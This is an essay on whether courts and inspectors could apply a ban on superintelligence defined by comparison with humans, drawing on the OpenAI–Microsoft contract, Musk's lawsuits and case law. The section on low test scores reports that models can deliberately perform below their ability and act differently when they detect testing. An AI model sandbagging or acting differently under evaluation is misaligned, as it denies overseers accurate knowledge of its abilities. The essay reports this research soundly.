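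Like machines, people can perform below their ability, for instance if they are tired, badly paid or unfamiliar with the equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the checklist used in the comparison of company reports, therefore calls for details of how many people took part, how testers recruited them, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use.

### Why nobody can test "all humans"

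An inspector may need to test only a few dozen well-chosen people on each task if the law compares AI with the typical professional. A comparison with all humans would require the inspector to find the best person at each task.

Suppose a field has 10,000 specialists and the inspector tests 100 of them, chosen at random. The sample has a 1% chance of including the best specialist and about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including anyone from the top 1%. Testing about 300 people would raise the chance of including someone from the top 1% to 95%, but the inspector would have to test 9,500 people to have a 95% chance of including the best specialist.

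If the inspector tested a sample like this for each of 1,000 tasks, the sample would include the best person at the task for only about ten of them. On the other tasks, the highest score in the sample would usually be lower than the highest score any human could get. The inspector would therefore tend to conclude too early that AI had surpassed all humans.

An inspector can use ratings to find and invite the best chess players, but few occupations have anything similar, and the best nurse or negotiator in the world may be unknown outside one workplace. Burnell and colleagues accept that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. They would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions about a system that scored in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties they list.

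Romero and colleagues try to get around the problem by estimating how the whole world's population would do. They take people's results on existing tests, such as international school exams, and ask a language model to adjust them for differences in age, schooling, language and so on. They then grade each question by how few people would answer it correctly, for example one in ten or one in a hundred. This might give a fair estimate for the average person, but it can't show how well the best person would do. A court might also object to an AI estimating the human score that another AI has to beat.

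### From single tasks to a total

An inspector applying a definition that counts the tasks on which AI outperforms people would have to judge each task separately, which takes a lot of testing. Suppose people succeed at a task half the time and the system 60% of the time. The inspector would need about 385 attempts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive.

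If each attempt takes a person seven hours, as a typical GDPval task does, 1,000 tasks would take 2.7 million hours of human work, which would cost about $135 million at $50 an hour. A government could afford that, and it is less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Pooling the results of all the tasks would be much cheaper, but it would only show whether the system succeeds more often than people overall, and the law in this example depends on the number of tasks at which the system is better.

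Mistakes in the separate verdicts also distort the total. If a share e of the verdicts are wrong, in either direction, and the system really outperforms people on a share p of the tasks, the inspector can expect to record this share of wins:

e + p(1 − 2e)

| True share of tasks won | Expected result if 10% of verdicts are wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% |

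Errors pull every result towards 50%. They do little harm if the legal threshold is "most", because they tend not to move a system across the halfway point. But if the threshold is 95%, even a system that is better than people at everything would fail. An inspector who knew the error rate could correct for it by working backwards from the formula, but the rate is usually unknown for tasks that are hard to grade.

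### Grading work that nobody fully understands

To grade an answer, the inspector needs someone who can tell whether it is good. Judging this becomes harder as AI gets better. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "post-comprehension regime" for the point at which people can no longer reliably set questions, check answers or judge difficulty.

One proposed method uses the fact that confirming a particular mistake can be much easier than checking a whole answer. Many mathematicians can judge whether one step of a 50-page proof follows from the one before, even though few people can certify the whole proof. AI systems look for specific errors in each other's answers, and people judge an alleged error only when the AI judges disagree about it. A test in mathematics with eight models produced stable rankings. However, an answer that passes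 may still contain an undetected error, and the method doesn't suit subjective work, such as a eulogy or a business strategy.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that a judge can certify that two answers differ but not that they are equally good, since the judge may be unable to see the difference. If an expert's plan and a much better plan from an AI both look excellent to the judge, the judge will record a tie. That tie would count towards a ban under the summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, where matching people is enough, but against one under a definition that says "outperform". Weak grading therefore makes the first definition too easy to meet and the second too hard.

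AI judges don't remove the problem. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites research in which different judges gave the same answers different scores, and in which AI judges gave higher marks to systems that made mistakes similar to the judges' own.

Some tasks escape these difficulties because something other than a grader's opinion settles the result:

- A computer can check a proof written in Lean, however hard it is for people to follow. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should.
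- The rules of a game decide who won.
- Events decide whether a forecast was right, although the inspector has to wait for them. It also takes many forecasts to separate skill from luck. Telling a system that answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly from a person who answers 55% correctly would take about 1,500 questions.

A law could list only tasks like mathematics and games, and inspectors would agree much more often. But AI is already strongest at those tasks, so inspectors would learn little from the results about its ability in teaching, management or medicine.

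### What a low score means

A low score alone doesn't show whether the system lacks the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or the system performed below its ability.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound. As an example of how weak testing can badly underestimate a model, they cite a computer security test in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of a certain kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

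Systems that perform below their ability are a newer concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have observed this in experiments, and that some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found so much of this awareness in Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests could not reliably show the model's real values.

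Further training can sometimes bring out an ability a system isn't showing. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works best when people can supply examples of the skill, and nobody can supply examples of a skill that no human has. The method is therefore weakest for the abilities that would make a system superintelligent.

With a modest baseline, such as the median adult, a test can show that a ban covers a system but can't show that a system falls outside the ban. With "all humans" as the baseline, a test can't show either. If the system beats everyone in the sample, a better human may exist, and if it loses, better testing might have made it win. The evidence that AI still loses to freelancers at many projects is strong, because many testers have tried hard to get good results from it, but it also depends on how well they tried.

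### Testing a system before it exists

A ban on developing superintelligence has to stop a company before it builds one, but an inspector can only test a system after the company has trained it, and by then the company has already broken the law. Blocking the release might also be too late, since Barnett and Thiergart warn that people could lose control of a powerful model when a company has only trained it and used it internally.

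One alternative is to predict a model's abilities before it is trained. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) recommended testing smaller models and extrapolating from them before deciding whether to train a larger one. It also warned that some abilities appear only in larger models, and that performance at some tasks gets worse with size before it gets better. A prediction that a future model will score well on a familiar test may be quite reliable, but a prediction that it will outperform the best humans at most of 1,000 tasks is less reliable, because it combines 1,000 uncertain forecasts with an uncertain human baseline.

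The inspector could instead test a model repeatedly during training and stop the work when it got close to the limit. This works only if the warning signs appear far enough ahead of the banned ability. Barnett and Thiergart write that the gap may be so small that the model crosses it between two tests, or that the warning signs and the ability may appear together.

Testing also takes time, during which AI keeps improving. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, as Faisal reported, the leading systems at the end of a six-month study could complete tasks about three times as long as those at the start. The tested system might also have improved, because developers can often get better results from a finished model by letting it use more computing power on each question.

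### The comparison with nuclear inspections

People who want an enforceable ban often point to nuclear safeguards. The LessWrong post *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban has to apply before any harm occurs and therefore needs thresholds as clear as the nuclear ones, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium.

These figures come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is the amount containing 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235.

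The post describes these quantities as banned, which isn't quite right. A country with a large civilian plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel may handle tonnes of plutonium under inspection. The significant quantity is the amount that inspectors aim to notice if it goes missing, and it doesn't set a legal limit on possession.

The figures are still useful, because different inspectors with good instruments will measure about the same weight. But they are weights of an ingredient, and inspectors never have to find out how well a bomb would work. The closest equivalent in AI is the computing power used for training, which inspectors could in principle measure before a system is finished, whereas a comparative definition depends on how the finished system performs.

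The amount of computing needed for a given AI ability is also less stable than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb, which depends on the designers' skill but doesn't shrink every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a computing limit set to catch a particular ability would be 243 times too high after five years. Someone who steals a trained model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium, and run it without repeating the training.

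Nuclear inspection is also less exact than it looks from the figures. In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argued that the significant quantities were about eight times too high. He also calculated that normal accounting errors at a large reprocessing plant could hide the loss of 8 kg of plutonium in about a month. The IAEA aimed to detect missing plutonium metal within a month, but it estimated that a prepared country could turn the metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days. Inspectors might therefore arrive too late, even though they have a physical material to weigh.

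### Two kinds of mistake

According to Cochran, the IAEA's advisers in the 1970s proposed numerical goals for the quantity of material, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm. AI definitions have not included such goals, though an AI inspector can also raise a false alarm, by banning a system that isn't superintelligent, or miss a violation, by allowing one that is.

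A wrong ban may ruin a developer, and a wrong approval could be a catastrophe or could make no difference at all. Suppose a wrong ban costs B and a wrong approval costs A. Banning is then the cheaper choice, on average, whenever the probability that the system is superintelligent is greater than:

B ÷ (A + B)

If wrongly approving a system is 99 times as bad as wrongly banning one, whoever decides should ban any system with more than a 1% chance of being superintelligent. No test can determine what the ratio should be, and people who think the worst risks are speculative would choose a much smaller ratio and so a much higher threshold.

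A strict policy produces many false alarms, because superintelligent systems are presumably rare. Suppose an inspector tests 100 systems, one of which is superintelligent, and the test classifies both superintelligent and ordinary systems correctly 95% of the time. It will probably flag the superintelligent system, but it will also flag about five of the other 99, so only about one flagged system in six is superintelligent. Someone who thinks missing a superintelligent system is 99 times as bad as banning an ordinary one should still ban all six, though the developers of the five ordinary systems could rightly object.

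*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the "evidence dilemma" behind this choice, in which early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for clear evidence may leave a risk unaddressed. Responding in stages can reduce the harm from false alarms. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had reached a dangerous level of ability. They didn't have to prove that the models were dangerous, and adding the safeguards unnecessarily would have done little harm. Acting without proof makes more sense for extra security or a short pause than for destroying a system or imprisoning its developers.

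### Which readings an inspector could apply

The table assumes that the law has already chosen its baseline and that the company has handed over a finished system.

| Reading | Could an inspector apply it? | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beats the median adult on a list of short tasks with known answers | Now | Keeping the questions secret |
| Experts prefer its work to a professional's on a list of office tasks | Now | Deciding how to count ties |
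| Beats the best human at chess | Now | Few tasks have such clear rankings and results |
| Beats the median educated adult in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties | At great expense | Tests of attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps |
| Beats 99% of skilled people at most of 1,000 tasks | At great expense | Each task needs hundreds of specialists |
| Beats the best human at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not at all | Nobody can find all the best humans or grade all the work |
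| Beats tens of thousands of experts who work for ten years | Not at all | Each task would take a decade and billions of dollars |

Genewein and colleagues use the last reading for superintelligence. If 20,000 experts each cost $100,000 a year, a single task would cost $20 billion.

The AI of 2026 has already met, or come close to meeting, most of the readings of the definition that an inspector could apply now. A law based on these readings would be enforceable, but it would cover many existing systems. Nobody can test the readings closest to what campaigners fear, even with an unlimited budget.

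If the company hasn't trained the system yet, an inspector can't measure any of the seven, including the one about chess. A ban on development would have to rely on a prediction of how the system will compare with people, or on something an inspector can measure beforehand, such as computing power.

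## Whether a court could apply such a definition

No court has decided what AGI means or whether any system qualifies, but the question has come up in a contract and in litigation. OpenAI and Microsoft made part of their partnership depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and Elon Musk asked judges in California to rule that an OpenAI model already was AGI.

### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

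When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the companies' later statements. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have ended if OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The only definition they had published was in OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

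OpenAI had an interest in reading those words loosely and Microsoft in reading them strictly, because reaching AGI would free OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft.

In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that the companies had privately agreed on a different test the year before. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, it would achieve AGI only when its systems had the "ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

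This test uses a sum of money instead of a comparison with humans, so it is much easier to argue about in court. It also suits the bargain, since Microsoft would lose its rights at about the time the investors could expect their full return. But it is a poor measure of ability. A narrow product that sold well enough could pass, and a system better than every human could fail if competition kept prices low. The test is also not entirely precise, because accountants can add up the profits a system has made, but its "ability to generate" them has to be forecast.

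On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI did not publish a definition for the panel to use. In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition was unchanged but still did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell whether the panel would measure profits or compare AI with workers.

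The October terms also made less depend on whether AGI had been reached, partly by relying on dates and quantities. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before OpenAI had declared it, a limit on computing power would apply.

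Six months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | the Charter's wording was the only public definition | OpenAI's board, according to Musk |
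| 2023, as reported in 2024 | systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | not stated in the report |
| October 2025 | unpublished | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel |
| April 2026 | nothing in the announced terms depends on it | nobody |

The two companies had excellent lawyers, billions of dollars at stake and years to improve the wording, yet they ended up relying on fixed dates and a cap instead. That is some evidence against using such definitions where a lot depends on them. It isn't conclusive, because the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. They could also replace the clause by agreement, whereas a prosecutor and a developer can't agree to rewrite a statute.

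### Musk's lawsuits

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company in a California state court on 29 February 2024, accusing it of abandoning what he called its founding agreement. In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked for a "judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and therefore fell outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a model that OpenAI was reportedly developing. The Decoder's *Elon Musk thinks GPT-4 is AGI, sues OpenAI* said a jury would probably have to decide what AGI was.

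Musk's evidence shows how such a case might have been argued. He claimed that GPT-4 reasoned better than "average humans", citing its scores in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, in the 99th percentile on a verbal reasoning test for graduate school admission, and of 77% on an exam for wine waiters. He also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

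Each of these points uses a different baseline. "Average humans" suggests the median adult, while the bar exam percentile compares GPT-4 with people who trained as lawyers. None of these baselines matches the Charter's, which would have required Musk to show that GPT-4 outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Taking the bar exam is not work that lawyers are paid to do. OpenAI's lawyers would also have pointed to the words "yet still incomplete".

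A judge might never have reached these questions. Musk himself said that OpenAI's non-profit board had the right to decide when OpenAI had attained AGI. When a contract gives a decision to one party, courts often ask only whether that party decided honestly, not whether it was right. Musk anticipated this by arguing that Microsoft and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had picked the new board members, and that these members lacked the expertise to decide independently. Microsoft, the other party to the licence, wasn't a defendant.

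Musk withdrew the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. According to Malay Mail (2024), he gave no reason and kept the right to sue again.

Musk filed a new *Complaint* (2024) in federal court on 5 August. In the last of its 15 claims, he sought declaratory relief, which is a ruling on the parties' rights. He first asked the judge to declare Microsoft's licence void. If the licence was valid, he wanted a declaration that GPT-4, two later versions of it and OpenAI's "next generation" models were AGI and so outside the licence. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces the claim. OpenAI denied that these models were AGI.

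This was the closest any court has come to the question, and Musk himself removed it. In November 2024, the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) raised the number of claims to 26 and added Microsoft as a defendant. Both parties to the licence were now in court, but the complaint did not request a declaration that a model was AGI, either in its claims or in its list of remedies. It refers instead to "AI/AGI technology", which makes it unnecessary to specify which of the two OpenAI had built.

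OpenAI wasn't consistent about the term either, although no issue in the case depended on the difference. In its answer of April 2025, OpenAI (2025) first described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". A few pages later, it described AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. A chess program arguably meets the first description. The second is stricter than either of OpenAI's published definitions, because a system must meet both.

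In her May 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the claim that Musk's emails with OpenAI's founders amounted to an express contract, but let him argue that the parties' conduct had created an implied one. She did not need to decide what AGI was. That October, in its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI asked her to decide four remaining claims without a trial: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of a charitable trust.

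Just before the trial in April 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that only the claims about unjust enrichment and the charitable trust remained. The Information called AGI the elephant in the courtroom, since OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity and the lawyers kept mentioning AGI. But Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that "this isn't a technical case", and she stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI.

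The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims on 18 May. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but an appeal could revive only the two claims that went to trial, and neither depends on whether a model is AGI.

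Courts often decide cases this way, on a deadline or on who had the right to sue, without resolving the main question. A legislature that expected judges to define "superintelligence" case by case might therefore wait a long time. In February 2024, Musk first asked a court whether GPT-4 was AGI. By the verdict 27 months later, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and few people still cared about the answer.

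### How judges apply similar words

Judges can usually apply loosely worded standards. In her May 2025 order, Gonzalez Rogers let Musk pursue a claim that Microsoft had given "substantial assistance or encouragement" to a breach of trust, and she didn't say how much assistance is substantial. Four better-known examples come from patent law, company law and criminal law.

Patent law also uses a human baseline. Nobody can patent an invention that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", an ordinary worker in the relevant field. This person is imaginary, so no one has to be tested. The parties' experts testify about what people in the field know, and the court decides what level of skill to assume.

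The choice of baseline can decide a case, as it did in *Daiichi Sankyo v. Apotex* (2007), which concerned a patent on treating ear infections with antibiotic drops. The trial judge took the ordinary person to be a family doctor or paediatrician and upheld the patent. On the same evidence, the appeal court held that the right person was a specialist who develops treatments for the ear. The treatment was obvious to such a specialist from earlier work with a similar antibiotic, so the court found the patent invalid.

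Patents also contain terms of degree. The patent in *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014) was for a heart-rate monitor on exercise machines, with two electrodes for each hand mounted "in spaced relationship", but it did not specify the distance between them. The appeal court had been upholding such wording unless it was "insolubly ambiguous". The US Supreme Court found that test too lenient. It held that a patent must inform people skilled in the field about the scope of the invention "with reasonable certainty" and sent the case back to the appeal court.

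The appeal court upheld the patent again in 2015. The gap between the electrodes had to be narrower than a hand, because both had to touch the same hand, but wide enough that they didn't act as one electrode. Within those limits, an engineer could find the right spacing by experiment, because at that spacing the electrical noise from the hand's muscles cancels out. "Spaced" was workable because an engineer could test whether the device did its job, but no similar experiment shows how many tasks make up "a broad range".

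The phrase "substantially all" is closer to the wording of AI definitions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors need shareholders' approval to sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. In 2004, the newspaper company Hollinger International wanted to sell the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph*, and its main shareholder demanded a vote. The group made up a little over half of the company's value. The judge, Leo Strine, held that "substantially all" means "essentially everything", and that slightly more than half does not qualify. After the sale, the company would still have a profitable newspaper business in Chicago.

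In 1981, however, another judge of the same court had decided in *Katz v. Bregman* that a subsidiary with 51% of a company's assets was "substantially all" of them. Strine thought earlier decisions like this one had strayed from the statute's words. Someone reading "essentially all cognitive tasks" in a statute would probably expect a figure well above 90%, but for some years a Delaware lawyer advising on "substantially all" had to warn clients about sales of around half their assets.

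Under English law, a person who kills while suffering from an abnormality of mental functioning is guilty of manslaughter rather than murder if, among other conditions, the abnormality "substantially impaired" certain abilities, such as self-control. A jury convicted Mark Golds of murder for killing his partner, and in *R v Golds* (2016) the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether "substantially" meant anything more than trivially.

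Lord Hughes explained that "substantial" can mean either real rather than imaginary, or large and important, as in "a substantial salary". The court chose the second meaning and upheld the conviction. It also held that a judge usually need not explain the word to a jury, but should do so if there is a risk that the jurors will misunderstand it.

*Golds* shows that courts can deal with ambiguity as well as vagueness. The judges chose between two meanings of "substantially impaired" and left juries to decide where the chosen meaning starts to apply. A court could likewise rule that "humans" in "outperforms humans" means, say, typical professionals, and then ask a jury whether the system outperforms them. But the courts were still settling the meaning of "substantially impaired" 59 years after Parliament first used the words in 1957.

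### What makes these words workable

In each of these cases the court could draw on more than the words themselves. Patent judges can hear from experts in an established trade. People who design pedals or treat ears share training and habits, so these experts can describe what an ordinary member of the trade knows. Earlier cases narrow the remaining questions, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the side with the burden of proof loses.

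| Words | What the court can compare with | Who must prove it, and how firmly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ordinary skill", and terms of degree in patents | knowledge and practice in one trade | whoever attacks the patent, by clear and convincing evidence |
| "Substantially all" | the company's accounts and its remaining business | usually the shareholder who objects, as more likely than not |
| "Substantially impaired" | psychiatrists' evidence about one person | the accused, as more likely than not |
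| "Outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks" | nothing settled | nobody knows until a statute or court says |

The hardest gap to fill is the missing trade, because nobody is an expert in what humans in general can do. A court could instead ask, for each occupation, whether the AI's work is better than an ordinary practitioner's, and lawyers could find good witnesses for that. But OpenAI's GDPval test alone covers 44 occupations, so the court would hear 88 experts if each side called one per occupation. It would still have to decide which occupations to include.

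AI experts could tell a court how a system scored, whether the test was fair and whether the developer had held the system back. But many of the disagreements about AGI in 2026 are between people who accept the same scores and read the definition differently. An expert witness can't settle those disagreements, because the meaning of a statute is a question for the judge.

Over time, courts would build up rulings on what "human" or "most" means, and these would remain useful for years, even if the systems in those cases were soon out of date. A ruling that a particular system falls below the threshold would be much less useful, since the next model might be above it. The first defendant would also face punishment under a rule that no court had yet explained.

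A rule on proof is the easiest to supply because a legislature can write one in a sentence. It may also matter more than anything else in the definition.

### The argument that courts use fuzzy words every day

TsviBT, a writer on LessWrong, has asked whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is really a problem, since the law already uses many fuzzy definitions. The implicit argument is roughly as follows.

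1. Courts apply vague words such as "reasonable" and "substantial" every day.
2. They do so consistently enough for people to plan around the results.
3. Whatever makes this possible also exists for AI, or could soon exist.
4. The mistakes that remain are tolerable.
5. Courts could therefore apply a definition that compares AI with humans.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is mostly true, although directors of Delaware companies might have doubted it in 1981. It also helps that few company sales fall near the line. Most involve either a small part of the business or nearly all of it, so the parties rarely need a judge. AI companies, by contrast, are all trying to build the most capable system they can, which under many readings means working close to the line all the time.

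The third premise is half true. A court could use expert witnesses and rules on proof, but it would have no settled trade or earlier cases to rely on.

The lawyer Katalina Hernandez argued against the fourth premise in September 2025, in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. She argues that if a court wrongly treats a murder as manslaughter, the result is tragic for the people involved but doesn't threaten civilisation. If a court wrongly allowed a company to build an uncontrollable AI, she argues, it might not get a chance to correct the mistake.

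Her second objection is that companies would go as close to the legal limit as they could. She compares this to tax law, where multinationals stay just short of illegal evasion and, as she puts it, get away with perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. She expects an AGI ban to look like the European Union's AI Act, which punishes companies mainly with fines and mostly after they have put a system on the market. In-house lawyers would look for grey areas, and companies would treat the fines as a business expense.

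The arithmetic supports her on fines. If a company expects to gain G from a forbidden system, would have to pay a fine of F, and has a probability c of losing in court, breaking the rule pays on average whenever:

G > c × F

The AI Act's highest fines are 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €35 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, 7% is $3.5 billion. If the definition is so unclear that the company has an even chance of winning in court, the expected fine is $1.75 billion, and the company could easily earn more than that from a leading model. A vague definition therefore weakens the penalty as well as the rule, because it lowers the chance that the company will be fined.

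### Answers to Hernandez

Hernandez's objection to fines doesn't apply to a ban enforced with prison sentences, because executives can't pass those on to customers. She accepts that the prospect of prison gives people a strong reason to avoid anything the ban might cover, and Sanders and Casar propose sentences of up to 20 years.

Precise rules are also probably no harder to work around than vague ones, because a company can know how close to a limit it may safely go only if the limit is exact. In October 2022, the United States restricted the export to China of chips that exceeded certain exact limits, including one on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with that speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, which put it outside the rules. Officials had to rewrite the rules a year later.

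A commenter on Hernandez's post who works in Tokyo made this point with Hernandez's own example. In his experience, Japan's tax authority is deliberately ambiguous about where it draws the line, and punishes companies that follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. It publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but doesn't consider itself bound by these answers if someone uses a loophole in bad faith. He admitted such a system could be corrupt or unstable, but thought the officials' professionalism prevented this.

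Western countries have tried milder versions. Since 2013, a very vague legal test has let Britain's tax authority cancel the benefit of tax schemes that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action.

Hernandez replied that she couldn't see the Japanese approach working in Europe, and that multinationals would move their most dangerous projects to countries with looser rules. The commenter answered that precise rules have the same problem, since any worldwide ban needs someone able to enforce it everywhere. He seems to be right about that. But the Japanese approach depends on trusting officials, and Gary Marcus's worry that authoritarians could "play games with the rules" of the Sanders–Casar bill applies fully to it.

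Another commenter argued that a precise ban can miss its purpose. The American ban on assault weapons listed particular models and features, many of them cosmetic, while powerful hunting rifles remained legal. He would rather have governments publish a list of forbidden methods and also forbid any new way of building a superintelligence. Hernandez replied that a company lawyer will be told to find a way around whatever governments finally sign.

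These replies don't refute her first objection, that mistakes could be catastrophic. That objection shows that wrongly permitting a system may be far worse than wrongly forbidding one, but not that a definition must be precise. A legislature could respond by keeping the definition vague and making the developer bear the risk of the vagueness. A third commenter similarly proposed starting with a definition that is too broad and narrowing it as people learn more. Hernandez agreed that nobody can wait for a perfect definition.

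### Who must prove what

The same evidence about a system can lead to different results in a contract dispute, a challenge to a regulator's order and a criminal trial. Suppose a court has ruled that "humans" means typical professionals and "most" means more than half of a published list of tasks. The tests are imperfect, and a sensible person who had heard all the evidence would put the chance that the system qualifies at 70%, or at 30% for a weaker system.

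| Case | What someone must show | 70% system | 30% system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract dispute | the company relying on AGI must show that it is more likely than not | qualifies | doesn't qualify |
| Challenge to a regulator's order | the developer must show that the regulator's finding was unreasonable or unlawful | order probably stands | order might stand |
| Application for a licence | the developer must show that the system probably doesn't qualify | refused | granted |
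| Criminal trial | prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it qualifies | acquitted | acquitted |

Courts rarely put numbers on these standards, so the percentages are only a guide.

A contract dispute is the easiest of the four for a judge. The parties chose the words, so the judge can check their drafts and emails to see what they meant. A private definition like the $100 billion test would override the ordinary meaning of AGI. If the words are too unclear to apply, the judge can refuse to enforce the clause. The loser usually loses money, and the ruling doesn't bind anyone else.

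A judge who reviews a regulator's order has a narrower job. In the United States, the judge often asks only whether the regulator had "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. An order can stand even if the judge would have decided differently. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to accept a regulator's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If Congress wrote "human" and the regulator read it as the median adult, a judge could read it as the best human instead and overturn every order based on the lower baseline. Congress could prevent this by expressly giving the regulator the power to define the word.

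Putting the burden of proof on the developer isn't unusual, since drug companies already have to prove that a new medicine works before they may sell it. With AI, the choice of who bears that burden could decide the case, because tests can show that a system has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. If a strict court required firm proof that a system does not outperform the median adult, hardly any developer of an advanced system could provide it. If prosecutors had to prove that a system outperforms all humans, they would hardly ever succeed, since nobody can test them all. Under either rule the court could reach a verdict quite easily, but the verdict would depend on the burden of proof rather than on test results.

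A vague definition is hardest to apply in a criminal trial. In *Golds*, the vague word was part of a partial defence, which the accused had to prove. In a criminal ban on superintelligence, the vague words would define the crime, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the system met the definition. One credible expert who interpreted the scores differently might raise enough doubt to acquit the developer.

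Apart from applying the constitutional limits on vague criminal laws, American judges resolve serious ambiguities in criminal statutes in favour of the accused. If "human" could mean either the median adult or the best human, this rule favours the best human, because that reading bans fewer systems. In *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Supreme Court said that a statute with both criminal and civil uses must have the same meaning in both. Adding prison sentences to a ban could therefore also narrow what the regulator can enforce in civil cases.

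Prosecutors would also have to prove what the developer knew. According to Reason, the penalties in the Sanders–Casar bill extend to reckless violations, and recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. Internal test results would be the best evidence that the developer knew of the risk. A company that never compared its systems with people would have fewer such results to hand over, so its lawyers might advise against making the comparison.

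The criminal standard of proof reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. The threshold for a ban was 1% for an inspector who thinks a wrong approval is 99 times as bad as a wrong ban, so no single standard of proof can serve both purposes.

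A legislature could give a regulator the power to order a developer to stop work on a system, even on fairly weak evidence, and make it a crime to continue after a valid order. The developer could challenge the order in court. Prosecutors would have to prove only that the developer received the order and ignored it, so the jury wouldn't need to know what superintelligence is.

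## Definitions that repair or drop the human comparison

A regulator's order to stop work can spare a jury from deciding what superintelligence is, but the regulator still needs a rule about which systems to stop. The drafters of that rule could keep the comparison with humans and make it exact, define superintelligence by the harm a system can do, or regulate dangerous AI without defining superintelligence.

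### Six requirements for a legal definition

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the lawyer Jonas Schuett (2019) proposes judging such rules by six requirements drawn from European and American law.

| Requirement | What it means | Legal origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not too wide | The definition leaves out cases that the law has no reason to regulate | proportionality |
| Not too narrow | It includes every case that the law ought to regulate | effectiveness |
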